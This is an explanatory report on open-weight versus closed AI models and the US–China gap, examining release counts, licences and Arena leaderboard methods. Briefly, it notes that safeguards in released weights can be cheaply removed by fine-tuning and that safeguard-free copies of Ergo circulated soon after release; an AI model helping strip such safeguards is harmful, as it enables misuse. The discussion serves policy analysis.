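# Open-weight and proprietary AI models, and the United States and China at the AI frontier: how the trends are measured

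## What open-weight and proprietary models are, and who releases them

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small piece of text. Everything the model has learned is stored in its weights, or parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts well. The largest models have trillions of them. To run the model, a computer converts the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in a series of layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token. Anyone with the weights and the fairly short program that orders the multiplications can run the model, and everyone else has to go through someone who has both.

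An open-weight model is one whose weights outsiders can download and run, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data and code. The developer of a proprietary, or closed, model keeps the weights and gives customers access through a hosted service, either a chat app or an API (application programming interface). The API lets other software send text to the model and receive answers for a price per token.

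The "frontier" is the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached by a given date. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, at the frontier on December 3, 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind. The usual definition of the frontier excludes unreleased models, which may have reached the same scores earlier.

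### What a download gives, and what it leaves out

People who have a model's weights can run it on machines they choose, without sending their prompts to the developer. Amazon's Ergo, for example, is an open-weight model that Amazon also hosts. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German guide to the model and its licence, customers in Frankfurt or Zurich can get the hosted version only with global routing, which means a data centre anywhere in the world may handle their requests. A company that runs the weights on its own servers can choose where its requests are handled.

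Anyone who has the weights can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples to adjust the weights for a particular task or style. Some closed developers offer limited fine-tuning through their APIs, but this is rarely enough for research. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, reviewed published studies and found that most of those that fine-tuned a model or examined its inner workings needed the weights. Studies that only asked a model questions and recorded its answers could use either open-weight or closed models.

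A downloaded model also stays the same, whereas a hosted one changes when its developer updates it and disappears when its developer retires it. This permanence worries people who study misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall a model once its weights are released, and that users can remove its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, at little cost. Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo on December 1, 2026, and the next day KIberblick reported that versions without the safeguards were already circulating on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open weights.

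A company that hosts its model can filter requests or cut off a customer, but one that releases the weights has to take its precautions beforehand. Moonshot, for example, removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the published model solves 81% of the problems in one of the company's internal tests, compared with 90.5% for the unrestricted version. An open-weight model's score can therefore understate what its developer is able to build.

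Training data and training code are usually missing from the download. Amazon published neither for Ergo, according to International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo*. Moonshot disclosed more about Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. It released the weights with a 47-page technical report on how the model was trained and what is needed to run it, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. But without the training data, outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch or check whether the developer trained it on questions from the tests later used to rank it.

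Size also limits who can run an open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, a common format. Compressing them to half a byte each still leaves 1.4 terabytes, far beyond any home computer, as IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* observes. *Beyond Release: Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems* (Solaiman et al., 2025) separates release, meaning whether a developer makes the parts of a system available, from access, meaning whether people have the computing power, the technical means and a practical reason to use them. It concludes that a closed model with a free chat window can be more accessible than an open one, and adds that a simple interface also widens access for people with bad intentions.

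### From unreleased to open source

"Open" and "closed" each cover a range of access levels. The data service GDELT Cloud sorts models into six classes of access. The table below uses those six and adds full open source as a seventh.

| Access | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | Nothing | The unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Hosted, no API | A chat app or website | The first ChatGPT model, until March 2023 |
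| API | A paid connection for their own software | ByteDance's Seed 2.0 |
| Weights, non-commercial | A download for research only | The first Llama models |
| Weights, restricted use | A download for business use, with conditions | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon Ergo |
| Weights, unrestricted | A download under a standard permissive licence | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Open source | Weights, code and enough about the data to rebuild the system | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI |

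The standard permissive licences are MIT and Apache 2.0, both originally written for ordinary software. They let anyone use, alter and resell the work with hardly any conditions. OpenAI, whose main products are closed, chose Apache 2.0 for its gpt-oss models and does not offer them through its own API.

Most of the argument over terms concerns the restricted class, where Moonshot's licences have grown stricter. In November 2025, the company licensed Kimi K2 Thinking under the MIT licence with one added condition. A business with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the model's name in its product, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. Moonshot kept that clause for Kimi K3 and added a stricter one. The Indian Express explains that any company that sells access to AI models and takes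 in more than $20 million a year now needs a separate agreement. The same two conditions apply to K3.1 Pro.

Amazon set the same $20 million limit for Ergo, but without the naming rule. The limit quickly applies to a large firm that sells a little model access on the side, because it counts the whole corporate group's revenue, not just revenue from Ergo. Meta's licence for its Llama models instead sets a threshold of 700 million monthly users. None of these clauses affects a small company that builds the model into its own product. Moonshot's and Amazon's apply to cloud businesses that might otherwise sell the model in competition with its maker.

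A licence may achieve little once a model's files are public. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese developers used Llama models for military purposes although Meta's terms prohibited it.

Open-source AI is a stricter standard than open-weight AI. The Open Source Initiative, which has long maintained the definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Hardly any prominent model qualifies. The browser maker Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases in its September 2026 survey, and none included the required information about training data, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. Companies and newspapers still say "open source" when they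 mean downloadable weights, so figures about "open-source models" should nearly always be read as figures about open-weight ones.

### Two comparisons that are easy to merge

How a developer releases a model and which country the developer works in are separate facts. All four combinations exist.

| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Ergo (Amazon) |
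| **China** | Dola-Seed-2.0 (ByteDance) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) |

The four were released at slightly different times. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced its model, Doubao 2.0, on February 14, 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *China’s ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for ‘agent era’*. The model, also called Seed 2.0, is available through ByteDance's apps and cloud service, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seed2.0 adds even more price pressure on Western AI models*. A successor, Seed 2.1, followed on June 23 through the same channels, according to 杨 (2026), in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*.

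It is hard to separate the comparison of open and closed models from the comparison of Chinese and American ones, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the American frontier is closed, as The Decoder notes in *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. The usual comparison, Kimi against Claude, is therefore between models that differ in both openness and country. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is three months behind, that comparison alone can't show how much of the delay comes from being open and how much from being Chinese.

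Ergo is American, like Claude, and open-weight, like Kimi, so it allows a comparison of open and closed models within the United States. Raschka put it about six months behind the closed frontier. On that index, American open models trail American closed ones by twice as long as open models trail closed ones worldwide, because Chinese developers keep the worldwide gap short. This comparison relies on one index on one day, and on Amazon's first open-weight model of its own.

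Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average, a result included in its *Open-weight models*. Its comparison of countries, which The Decoder reported a little later, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. One likely reason for the difference is that Meta, an American company, made some of the best open models in the earlier part of that period. The two gaps are easy to confuse in headlines. Tom's Hardware announced that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind the American frontier, but the underlying estimate, from Mozilla, compared open models with closed ones. The two gaps are much the same while the best open model is Chinese and the best closed one is American. They would differ if an American company released the best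 open model, or if the strongest Chinese model were closed.

Closed Chinese models get little attention. When Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, it included the scores of five closed models for reference, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. Yet some closed Chinese models are widely used. At the end of 2025, ByteDance's Doubao was China's most used chatbot app, with 155 million weekly users, according to The Straits Times.

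The table's cells should list models rather than companies, because OpenAI and ByteDance each have models in both columns. ByteDance has published open weights alongside its closed flagship. The table has no row for France's Mistral, which regularly publishes open weights.

### The main releases since 2023

Meta announced the first Llama models on February 24, 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, for non-commercial use, and within about a week someone leaked them publicly. On March 14, OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model available, without disclosing its size, design or any details of its training data. That July, Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. On July 23, 2024, it released Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and is far larger than Meta's earlier open models.

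The centre of open-weight development then moved to China. On January 20, 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 under the MIT licence. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem at length before answering. Its closest rival at the time was a closed OpenAI model. Other Chinese firms followed. Baidu, whose chief executive had argued for closed models, opened its Ernie 4.5 series in June, and Moonshot released the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in July. The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek* compared K2 to DeepSeek's breakthrough. By the end of 2025, researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI had listed more than a dozen Chinese organisations besides DeepSeek that openly published strong models, including Alibaba, Tencent and Z.ai.

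In the United States, Meta's Llama 4 fell short of expectations. The federal government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described open models as a strategic asset, and in August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. According to The Decoder, the Stanford researchers see that release as a direct response to Chinese competition.

Moonshot released its two big models of 2026 in stages. Kimi K3 was available only through the company's own service from mid-July until its weights came out on July 27. K3.1 Pro went on sale through the API on October 23, with a promise, quoted in The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, to release the weights by November 4. Moonshot did so on that date (Chinese reports give November 5 because of the time difference). K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was therefore closed in practice for twelve days.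 Anyone who calculates how far open models lag has to decide whether to count from the API launch or from the release of the weights, and Raschka counts from the release of the weights.

Amazon's Ergo followed on December 1, with 1.1 trillion parameters. It handles only text, and Amazon built it mainly for programming and for agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The open-weight half of Amazon's comparison included models from Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral, and from the American companies Nvidia and Thinking Machines. KIberblick notes that DeepSeek was missing.

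### Who measures the trends

The figures on these models come from a handful of organisations. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey, gathers statistics on model releases, performance and investment, and the press quotes it more than any other source. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capability scale and maintains a database of models, which its *Data on AI Models* (2025) describes as updated daily. Artificial Analysis, a private firm, runs its own tests on new models and publishes a composite score. It changes the tests from time to time, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

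Arena ranks models by the votes of users who see two anonymous answers side by side. It also runs a newer leaderboard for agents, which, according to IT之家, uses evidence from real working sessions, such as failed commands and users' complaints, instead of votes.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, run their own tests of models, with particular attention to security risks. Mozilla's report combines a survey of about 1,400 developers with traffic data and other people's benchmarks. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

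## Counting model releases by country, sector and access

One way to compare countries, or open and closed development, is to count the models each produces. The most widely quoted count is in the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It lists 95 notable models released in 2025, including 50 from the United States and 30 from China. Stanford took the list from Epoch AI, so these counts depend on Epoch's criteria for a notable model.

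### How a model gets onto the list

Epoch AI maintains a dataset of machine learning models that have been trained and reliably documented. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, it held 3,731 models in November 2026, of which 1,128 met at least one criterion for notability. Epoch AI's *Downloads* recommends this smaller group for data analysis, and the AI Index counts the same group.

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets out the criteria. A model needs only one of the following:

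- over 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- over a million monthly users
- better performance than any existing model at a task of genuine interest, usually shown on a recognised benchmark
- comparable historical significance
- comparable notability in the judgment of Epoch AI's staff

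Once the most expensive training run costs more than $100 million, 1% of its cost is more than $1 million, and the cost threshold rises with each new record. When a developer releases one model in several sizes, Epoch AI normally lists only the version that used the most computing power, so a large family of open-weight models may get a single entry.

Epoch AI runs an automated web search for new models every week, and its staff add others by hand. It aims to list major models within two weeks of release, but less prominent ones can take months. Recent models are also harder to judge because citations and historical significance build up slowly. The Our World in Data dataset *Annual number of AI systems by researcher affiliation* (2025) includes an older note on this problem, in which Epoch AI's researchers wrote that for models from 2020 onward "we fall back to a subjective selection".

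The AI Index assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there. A model with authors in Beijing and Seattle counts once for China and once for the United States, so national totals can add up to more than the number of models. Sector also depends on where the authors work. Epoch AI labels a model an industry–academia collaboration when at least 30% of its authors come from each sector.

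### The figures for 2025

South Korea ranked third, after the United States and China, with five models. Four of them came from LG AI Research, part of the LG electronics group. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one model each.

Multinational companies are hard to assign to a single country. Stanford HAI's count of 12 models for Google includes those from Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The United Kingdom's total is one, so at most one of the 12 was counted as British.

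| Organisation | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 |
| Google | 12 |
| Alibaba | 11 |
| Anthropic | 7 |
| xAI | 5 |
| DeepSeek, LG AI Research, Tsinghua University | 4 each |
| ByteDance, Meta, Moonshot AI, University of Illinois, Z.ai | 3 each |

OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together made about 44% of the models. Because every entry counts the same, some of OpenAI's lead over Anthropic may come from how often each company releases separately named versions.

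Of the 95 models, companies produced 87, universities produced one, and companies and universities produced five together. The remaining two fell into other categories. Universities contributed to more than the one model counted as academic, since Tsinghua and Illinois have seven entries between them. Most of those must be joint work that Epoch AI lists under another category.

The criteria also favour companies, because few universities can spend $1 million on training a model and academic papers take years to collect 5,000 citations. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted no academic models for 2024, but noted that this meant only that Epoch AI had not identified any as notable.

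### Later additions change past years

Both editions of the AI Index reported that the number of notable models had fallen from the year before. In the 2025 edition, the total fell 42%, from 105 in 2023 to 61 in 2024, and Stanford HAI suggested that larger training runs and the difficulty of finding new approaches might be responsible. But Epoch AI kept adding models from both years, and the next edition reported totals of 119 and 98 for the same two years, a drop of 18%.

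| Year of release | Count in the 2025 edition | Count in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 51 | 37 |
| 2020 | 54 | 50 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | – | 95 |

The decline in the 2026 edition, from 98 in 2024 to 95 in 2025, is too small to mean much. Stanford HAI used a copy of the dataset from February 12, 2026, six weeks after 2025 ended. The total for 2024 grew by 37 after it was first published. If the total for 2025 grows by four and the total for 2024 doesn't change, the decline will become an increase.

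The counts for some older years fell between the two editions. A change in Epoch AI's citation rule may be the reason, since a stricter rule would remove older papers that had qualified on citations alone. Epoch AI's criteria now require over 5,000 citations, but its main dataset page still gives the threshold as 1,000, and its *Changelog* has no entry for the change.

The revisions matter most for the comparison between countries. The 2025 edition counted 40 models from the United States and 15 from China for 2024. The counts for 2025 are 50 and 30, but Stanford HAI states that releases fell that year in all major geographic areas. If that is right, the revised totals for 2024 must be at least 51 for the United States and 31 for China. The revisions would then have raised the American count by at least a quarter and more than doubled China's, so comparing the original 2024 counts with those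 for 2025 would wrongly suggest that China doubled its output in a year. China's share of all notable models would have been about 32% or more in 2024, and so would not have risen in 2025, when it was 32%.

Stanford HAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition that Epoch AI may overlook releases from countries that receive less coverage, which is consistent with this pattern. The first count for a given year probably understates China's output more than America's.

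The latest full-year figures are for 2025. Epoch AI was still updating its files in late November 2026, and Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) marks 2026 as incomplete in a chart dated November 26. Judging by the 2024 figure, even a total taken on December 31 would probably be too low.

### Access and training code since 2020

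Epoch AI also records how outsiders can use each model. In the table below, "API only" means that a model has an API but no downloadable weights. The figures come from the charts in the 2026 edition, so they include the later additions.

| Year | Notable models | API only | Unrestricted open weights | Training code unreleased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 50 | under 10 | 26 (52%) | 25 (50%) |
| 2021 | 78 | under 10 | 33 (42%) | 38 (49%) |
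| 2022 | 91 | under 10 | 30 (33%) | 54 (59%) |
| 2023 | 119 | 20 (17%) | 22 (18%) | 76 (64%) |
| 2024 | 98 | 30 (31%) | 15 (15%) | 80 (82%) |
| 2025 | 95 | 45 (47%) | 26 (27%) | 80 (84%) |

API-only release became the most common type of access, and unrestricted open weights came second in 2025. The other 24 models that year had a different type of access, or one that Epoch AI could not determine.

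Stanford HAI describes the trend as a shift towards controlled access, which is true of model weights. But many earlier models were not available to outsiders in any form. In 2020, 21 of the 50 notable models were unreleased, which usually meant that a company had published a paper about a model without giving outsiders access to it. In 2024, only 16 of 98 were unreleased. Part of the growth in API access therefore came from companies selling access to the kind of model they had previously kept to themselves.

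Unrestricted open weights declined until 2024 and then recovered, from 15 models to 26. Chinese developers probably contributed to the recovery. The Stanford analysis reported by The Decoder found that licences for Chinese open-weight models had become increasingly permissive, which would move models from the restricted to the unrestricted category. The AI Index does not break access down by country, so its figures cannot confirm this.

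In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as came without any training code. In 2025, developers withheld the code for 80 of 95 notable models and released it as open source for four. The 80 include at least 11 of the 26 models with unrestricted weights, because developers withheld the code for all but 15 of the 95.

Luong (2026) writes in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, that most Chinese labs publish their models' source code and weights. China had 30 notable models in 2025, but only four models from all countries had open-source training code. The source code that most Chinese labs publish must therefore usually be the code that runs the model, not the code that trained it.

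Comparing one edition with the next exaggerates this trend as well. The share of models lacking training code was 84% for 2025. For 2024, the 2025 edition reported 61%, but the revised share is 82%, after Epoch AI added models and reclassified some already on the list. The share of models released only through an API rose substantially on either count, from 33% (original) or 31% (revised) in 2024 to 47% in 2025.

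### What one entry is worth

A count gives a specialised model that led on one benchmark the same weight as the most capable general model in the world. According to Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries, every model at the frontier of its capability scale since 2023 has been American, so none of China's 30 notable models in 2025 was the most capable overall when it was released. The ratio of 50 to 30 compares how many notable models the countries produced, and is a poor measure of how good their best ones were.

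The criteria may also put Chinese models at a disadvantage. A general-purpose model that comes second to an American one does not qualify as the best existing model, though it may still qualify by leading on a particular task. Otherwise it has to qualify through its cost, users or citations. A good model that was trained cheaply may miss the cost threshold too, and its inclusion then depends on the discretion of Epoch AI's staff, who give unusually good performance for the price as one reason to include a model.

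Epoch AI keeps another count that requires less judgment. It covers every known model trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs. According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), that much computing costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Epoch AI searched non-English media and Chinese sources for these models but may have missed some that companies keep secret. A model developed jointly across countries again counts for each of them.

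On this measure, Epoch AI found that the United States had developed over half of the known models and China a quarter, a share that was growing. The European Union had developed 45 and the United Kingdom 42. The United States and China also rank first and second in the count of notable models, so Epoch AI's judgment alone is unlikely to have produced the American lead.

The large-scale count uses a fixed threshold, which many models that nobody would call notable now pass easily because computing has become cheaper. Researchers also have to estimate the computing power used to train many models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released several of their largest models without figures for size, training data or training time. Those models are so far above the threshold that an error in the estimate rarely affects whether they are counted, but it can for a model close to the threshold.

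### More API-only releases and more strong open models

The AI Index's finding that release is becoming more controlled is compatible with the many reports of a boom in open-weight models, partly because the share of models with open weights can fall even if their number doesn't. There were 26 notable models with unrestricted weights in 2020 and again in 2025, but their share halved because the total nearly doubled. Between 2024 and 2025, API-only models and unrestricted open-weight models both increased, in number and as a share, while other types of access declined.

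Different developers are behind the two trends. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which mainly sell access to closed models, together had 43 entries in 2025. Some of these, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models, have open weights, but the four American companies released models often enough to raise the API share. Meanwhile, most leading Chinese developers published their models' weights.

Reports of an open-weight boom also count many models that Epoch AI's list leaves out. Stanford HAI notes that uploads to Hugging Face have tripled since 2023. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had over 100,000 derivatives there by March 2026, according to Luong. A derivative is an altered version of a model, such as a fine-tuned one. Very few derivatives could meet any of the criteria for notability, so they hardly affect the API share.

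The open-weight models on the list have also become more capable relative to closed ones. A count by access type does not show this, because it counts an open-weight model far behind the frontier the same as one a few months behind. For a business that wants to run a model on its own servers, one strong new open-weight release every few months is enough, even if several times as many closed models come out.

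## Leaderboards built on human votes

The most widely quoted ranking of models by quality comes from Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and then Arena, and a company now runs it. As of November 22, 2026, its main board for written chat, the Text Arena, ranked 427 models based on 9.24 million votes (Arena, 2026). Stanford's AI Index uses Arena scores for its headline comparisons of open with closed models, and of China with the United States.

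### From a vote to a score

A user types a prompt, and the site sends it to two models. Their answers appear side by side without the models' names. The user picks the better one or declares a tie, and only then learns which models wrote them. Votes cast after the names appear do not count, as Contrary Research explains in its profile of the company.

Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives every model one score and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. If one model leads another by *d* points, then

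expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

The formula predicts that a model will win 50% of the votes against an opponent with the same score, 64% with a lead of 100 points, and 91% with a lead of 400 points. A computer looks for the scores that make the whole record of votes most probable. Shared opponents make it possible to compare two models that have never been paired. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200, and the formula predicts that A would win 76% of the votes against C.

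People often call these scores Elo ratings, after the chess system. In chess, each game moves the two players' ratings up or down a little. Arena worked that way at first, but now fits all the votes together, so their order doesn't affect the scores.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes how the company filters and weights votes before fitting the scores. It discards votes where the user tried to make a model reveal its name, less than 4% of the total. It thins out prompts that many people submit word for word, which removes about 10%, and drops users whose voting looks random. It also gives less weight to pairings that occur often, so that popular models don't dominate the result.

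Each score comes with a confidence interval, a range that shows how much the score could have differed by chance, depending on which votes came in. Arena used to estimate this range by redrawing the votes at random many times and recalculating the scores. Since July 2025 it has used a formula that gives nearly the same ranges with far less computing. More votes make the range narrower. In a table from November 18, 2026, Arena gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 1,487 ± 4 from 41,402 votes, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 1,485 ± 10 from 3,995. K3.1 Pro ranked 24th, but its range was consistent with any rank from 9th to 50th. The intervals account only for chance, so if Arena's users want different things from other people, more votes will not correct for that.

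Voters also tend to prefer long answers with a lot of formatting. Arena corrects for this with "style control", which adds measures of each answer's length and formatting (headings, lists, bold text) to the Bradley–Terry fit. The fit estimates how much these features affect votes and leaves that effect out of each model's score.

Arena has used the same technique against other biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary chats on the site into comparisons between two random models. In the resulting votes, users favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to the fit to correct for each bias. These corrections work only for features that someone has thought to measure, so a flattering or overconfident tone could still win votes.

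### The gaps since 2023

Stanford HAI tracked the best model in each group up to March 2026, with style control on. The win rates below come from the formula, and the last column has the percentages the AI Index published.

| Comparison | Date | Lead in points | Expected win rate | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed over open-weight | May 2023 | 174 | 73.1% | 15.2% |
| Closed over open-weight | August 2024 | 7 | 51.0% | 0.5% |
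| Closed over open-weight | March 2026 | 49 | 57.0% | 3.4% |
| United States over China | February 2025 | 5 | 50.7% | 0.4% |
| United States over China | March 2026 | 39 | 55.6% | 2.7% |

In May 2023, the leading closed model was GPT-4 and the leading open one was Vicuna-13B, a small model that academics had built on the leaked Llama weights. Larger open models, above all Llama 3.1 405B, had nearly eliminated the gap by August 2024. The gap widened again when developers of closed models released stronger ones, such as OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 1,454.

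The gap between the countries was smallest in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 scored 1,400 and OpenAI's o1 scored 1,405. In one passage, Stanford HAI writes that DeepSeek "matched and surpassed" the best American systems. A five-point difference is about the size of the error in a well-tested model's score, so it is fair to say that DeepSeek matched them but doubtful that it surpassed them.

The two gaps for March 2026 differ by ten points because the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was closed. It scored 1,464 points, ten more than GLM-5.

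A casual user might not notice a lead of 39 points. Roughly a quarter of Text Arena votes are ties, and each tie counts as half a win for both sides. The 55.6% win rate at that lead therefore means about 43 wins, 25 ties and 32 losses per 100 comparisons. With a lead of 174 points and the same share of ties, there would be about 61 wins and 14 losses.

*The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), a summary by the Japanese bank MUFG, lists Arena's top five models each July from 2023 to 2026. An open-weight model ranked fifth in 2023 (Guanaco-33B) and 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B), but none made the list in 2025 or 2026. No Chinese model appears in any year. Top-five lists are a crude measure because one company can fill several places with versions of the same model, as Google did in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and its preview.

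### Why the percentages mean nothing

The AI Index calculated its 2.7% by dividing the 39-point lead by the Chinese model's 1,464 points. This treats zero points as though it meant no ability. But the formula uses only the differences between scores, so Arena could add any number to every score without changing the predictions. Adding 1,000 would change the American lead to 1.6% and subtracting 1,000 would change it to 8.4%, while the predicted share of votes for the American model would stay at 55.6%.

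Arena has published scores with different starting points. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's introduction to its ranking software, includes an example table in which OpenAI's o3 has about 1,079 points. The same model had over 1,400 on the Text Arena in November 2026.

The AI Index is also inconsistent about what it divides by. It gives the closed lead of 49 points as 3.4% in the main text and 3.3% in the chapter's highlights, apparently because one figure uses the open model's score and the other the closed model's. Comparing percentages over time is also a problem because the best scores have risen by hundreds of points since 2023, so a gap that stayed the same size in points would shrink as a percentage. The closed lead in March 2026 was 28% of its May 2023 size when measured in points, but less than a quarter when measured as a percentage.

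Rankings, leads in points and expected win rates don't depend on where the scale starts. Claude Opus 4.6 was therefore 39 points ahead of the best Chinese model wherever the scale starts, and closed models' lead fell from 174 points to 7 before growing to 49. But the scores don't justify saying that the American model was 2.7% better, or comparing that figure with a percentage gap on an exam, where zero means that every answer was wrong. Stanford HAI's statement that the gap between the countries has "effectively closed" has to rest on the win rate, which measures only what people prefer in a chat.

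Another advantage of win rates over points is that they don't depend on the 400 in the formula, which is also a convention, inherited from chess. A different number would stretch or shrink every gap in points.

### The standings in late 2026

On November 22, the top 15 models on the Text Arena were all American and closed. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, followed by two other Gemini 4 models and Meta's Muse Wonder. Anthropic had eight of the 15. Meta had led open-weight development in 2023 and 2024, and its best score in the AI Index's March chart was 1,335. After it began entering closed models, its best score rose to 1,512.

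Arena's table of November 18 makes it possible to separate openness from country.

| | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 1,526 (Google, Gemini 4 Carbon) | 1,452 (Google, Gemma 4 31B) |
| **China** | 1,484 (Alibaba) | 1,487 (Moonshot AI, Kimi K3) |

Closed models led open-weight models by 39 points overall, and American models led Chinese models by the same amount, because both comparisons were now between Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3. Allowing for the uncertainty in both scores, the true difference was probably between 28 and 50 points, or a win rate of 54% to 57%. Since March, the lead of closed models had shrunk by ten points, while the American lead had not changed.

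Within the United States, closed models led open ones by 74 points, enough to win about 60% of votes. Within China there was no measurable difference. The United States led China by 42 points among closed models, but China led by 35 among open-weight models. Amazon's Ergo, which came out two weeks too late for this table, might reduce China's lead. Gemma 4 31B, the best American open model in the table, has 31 billion parameters, about a ninetieth of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, so the open-weight comparison is partly one of size.

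The size of the gap also depends on how Arena scores the votes. In a second table for the same date, which leaves out ties, Arena gave the best Google model 1,550 points and Kimi K3 1,501, a lead of 49 points instead of 39.

The gap between models also depends on the subject of the prompts. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was 46 points behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Text Arena overall. On prompts about software, it was 20 points behind, at 1,529 to Gemini's 1,549, which corresponds to a 53% win rate for Gemini.

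Chinese models have done best in programming. NDTV reported that in July 2026 Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to reach first place on Arena's separate coding leaderboard, within hours of its launch. The top five models on the Text Arena that week were all American. Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, so people had probably cast most of K3's votes before the launch, while the model was still anonymous. Moonshot had not yet released K3's weights, so the model was still closed in practice when it took first place.

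That first-place ranking is out of date. By the end of September, Arena had added Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to the coding leaderboard.

Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, charted the best open and closed scores over three years and describes a repeating cycle in which closed models pull ahead and open models catch up. Open models never held a clear lead in that time. The AI Index series fits this description, but the cycle has repeated too few times in three years to show that it will continue.

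### Private tests and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of Arena. It examines two million comparisons involving 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose open-weight models compete on the board. They began the study after noticing that users saw one of their own models less often than its closed rivals, and they disclose this interest in the paper.

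Singh and colleagues object mainly to private testing. Arena let some companies enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names, look at the scores, and release only the version they liked best. Between January and March 2025, the researchers found 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main board. They found none from academic labs and suspect that only some developers knew about the option.

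Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck and the company keeps the highest. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of their Aya-Vision-8B model without telling Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model that had both done well in their own tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The 38-point gap between two candidates for the same release is almost as large as the whole American lead over China, although both scores had wide margins of error.

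How much a company could gain from 10 or 27 attempts is harder to estimate. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Luck alone would produce less. If each score is uncertain by 20 points in either direction, the best of 10 identical versions would on average score about 16 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. Larger gains require versions that differ in how much voters like them.

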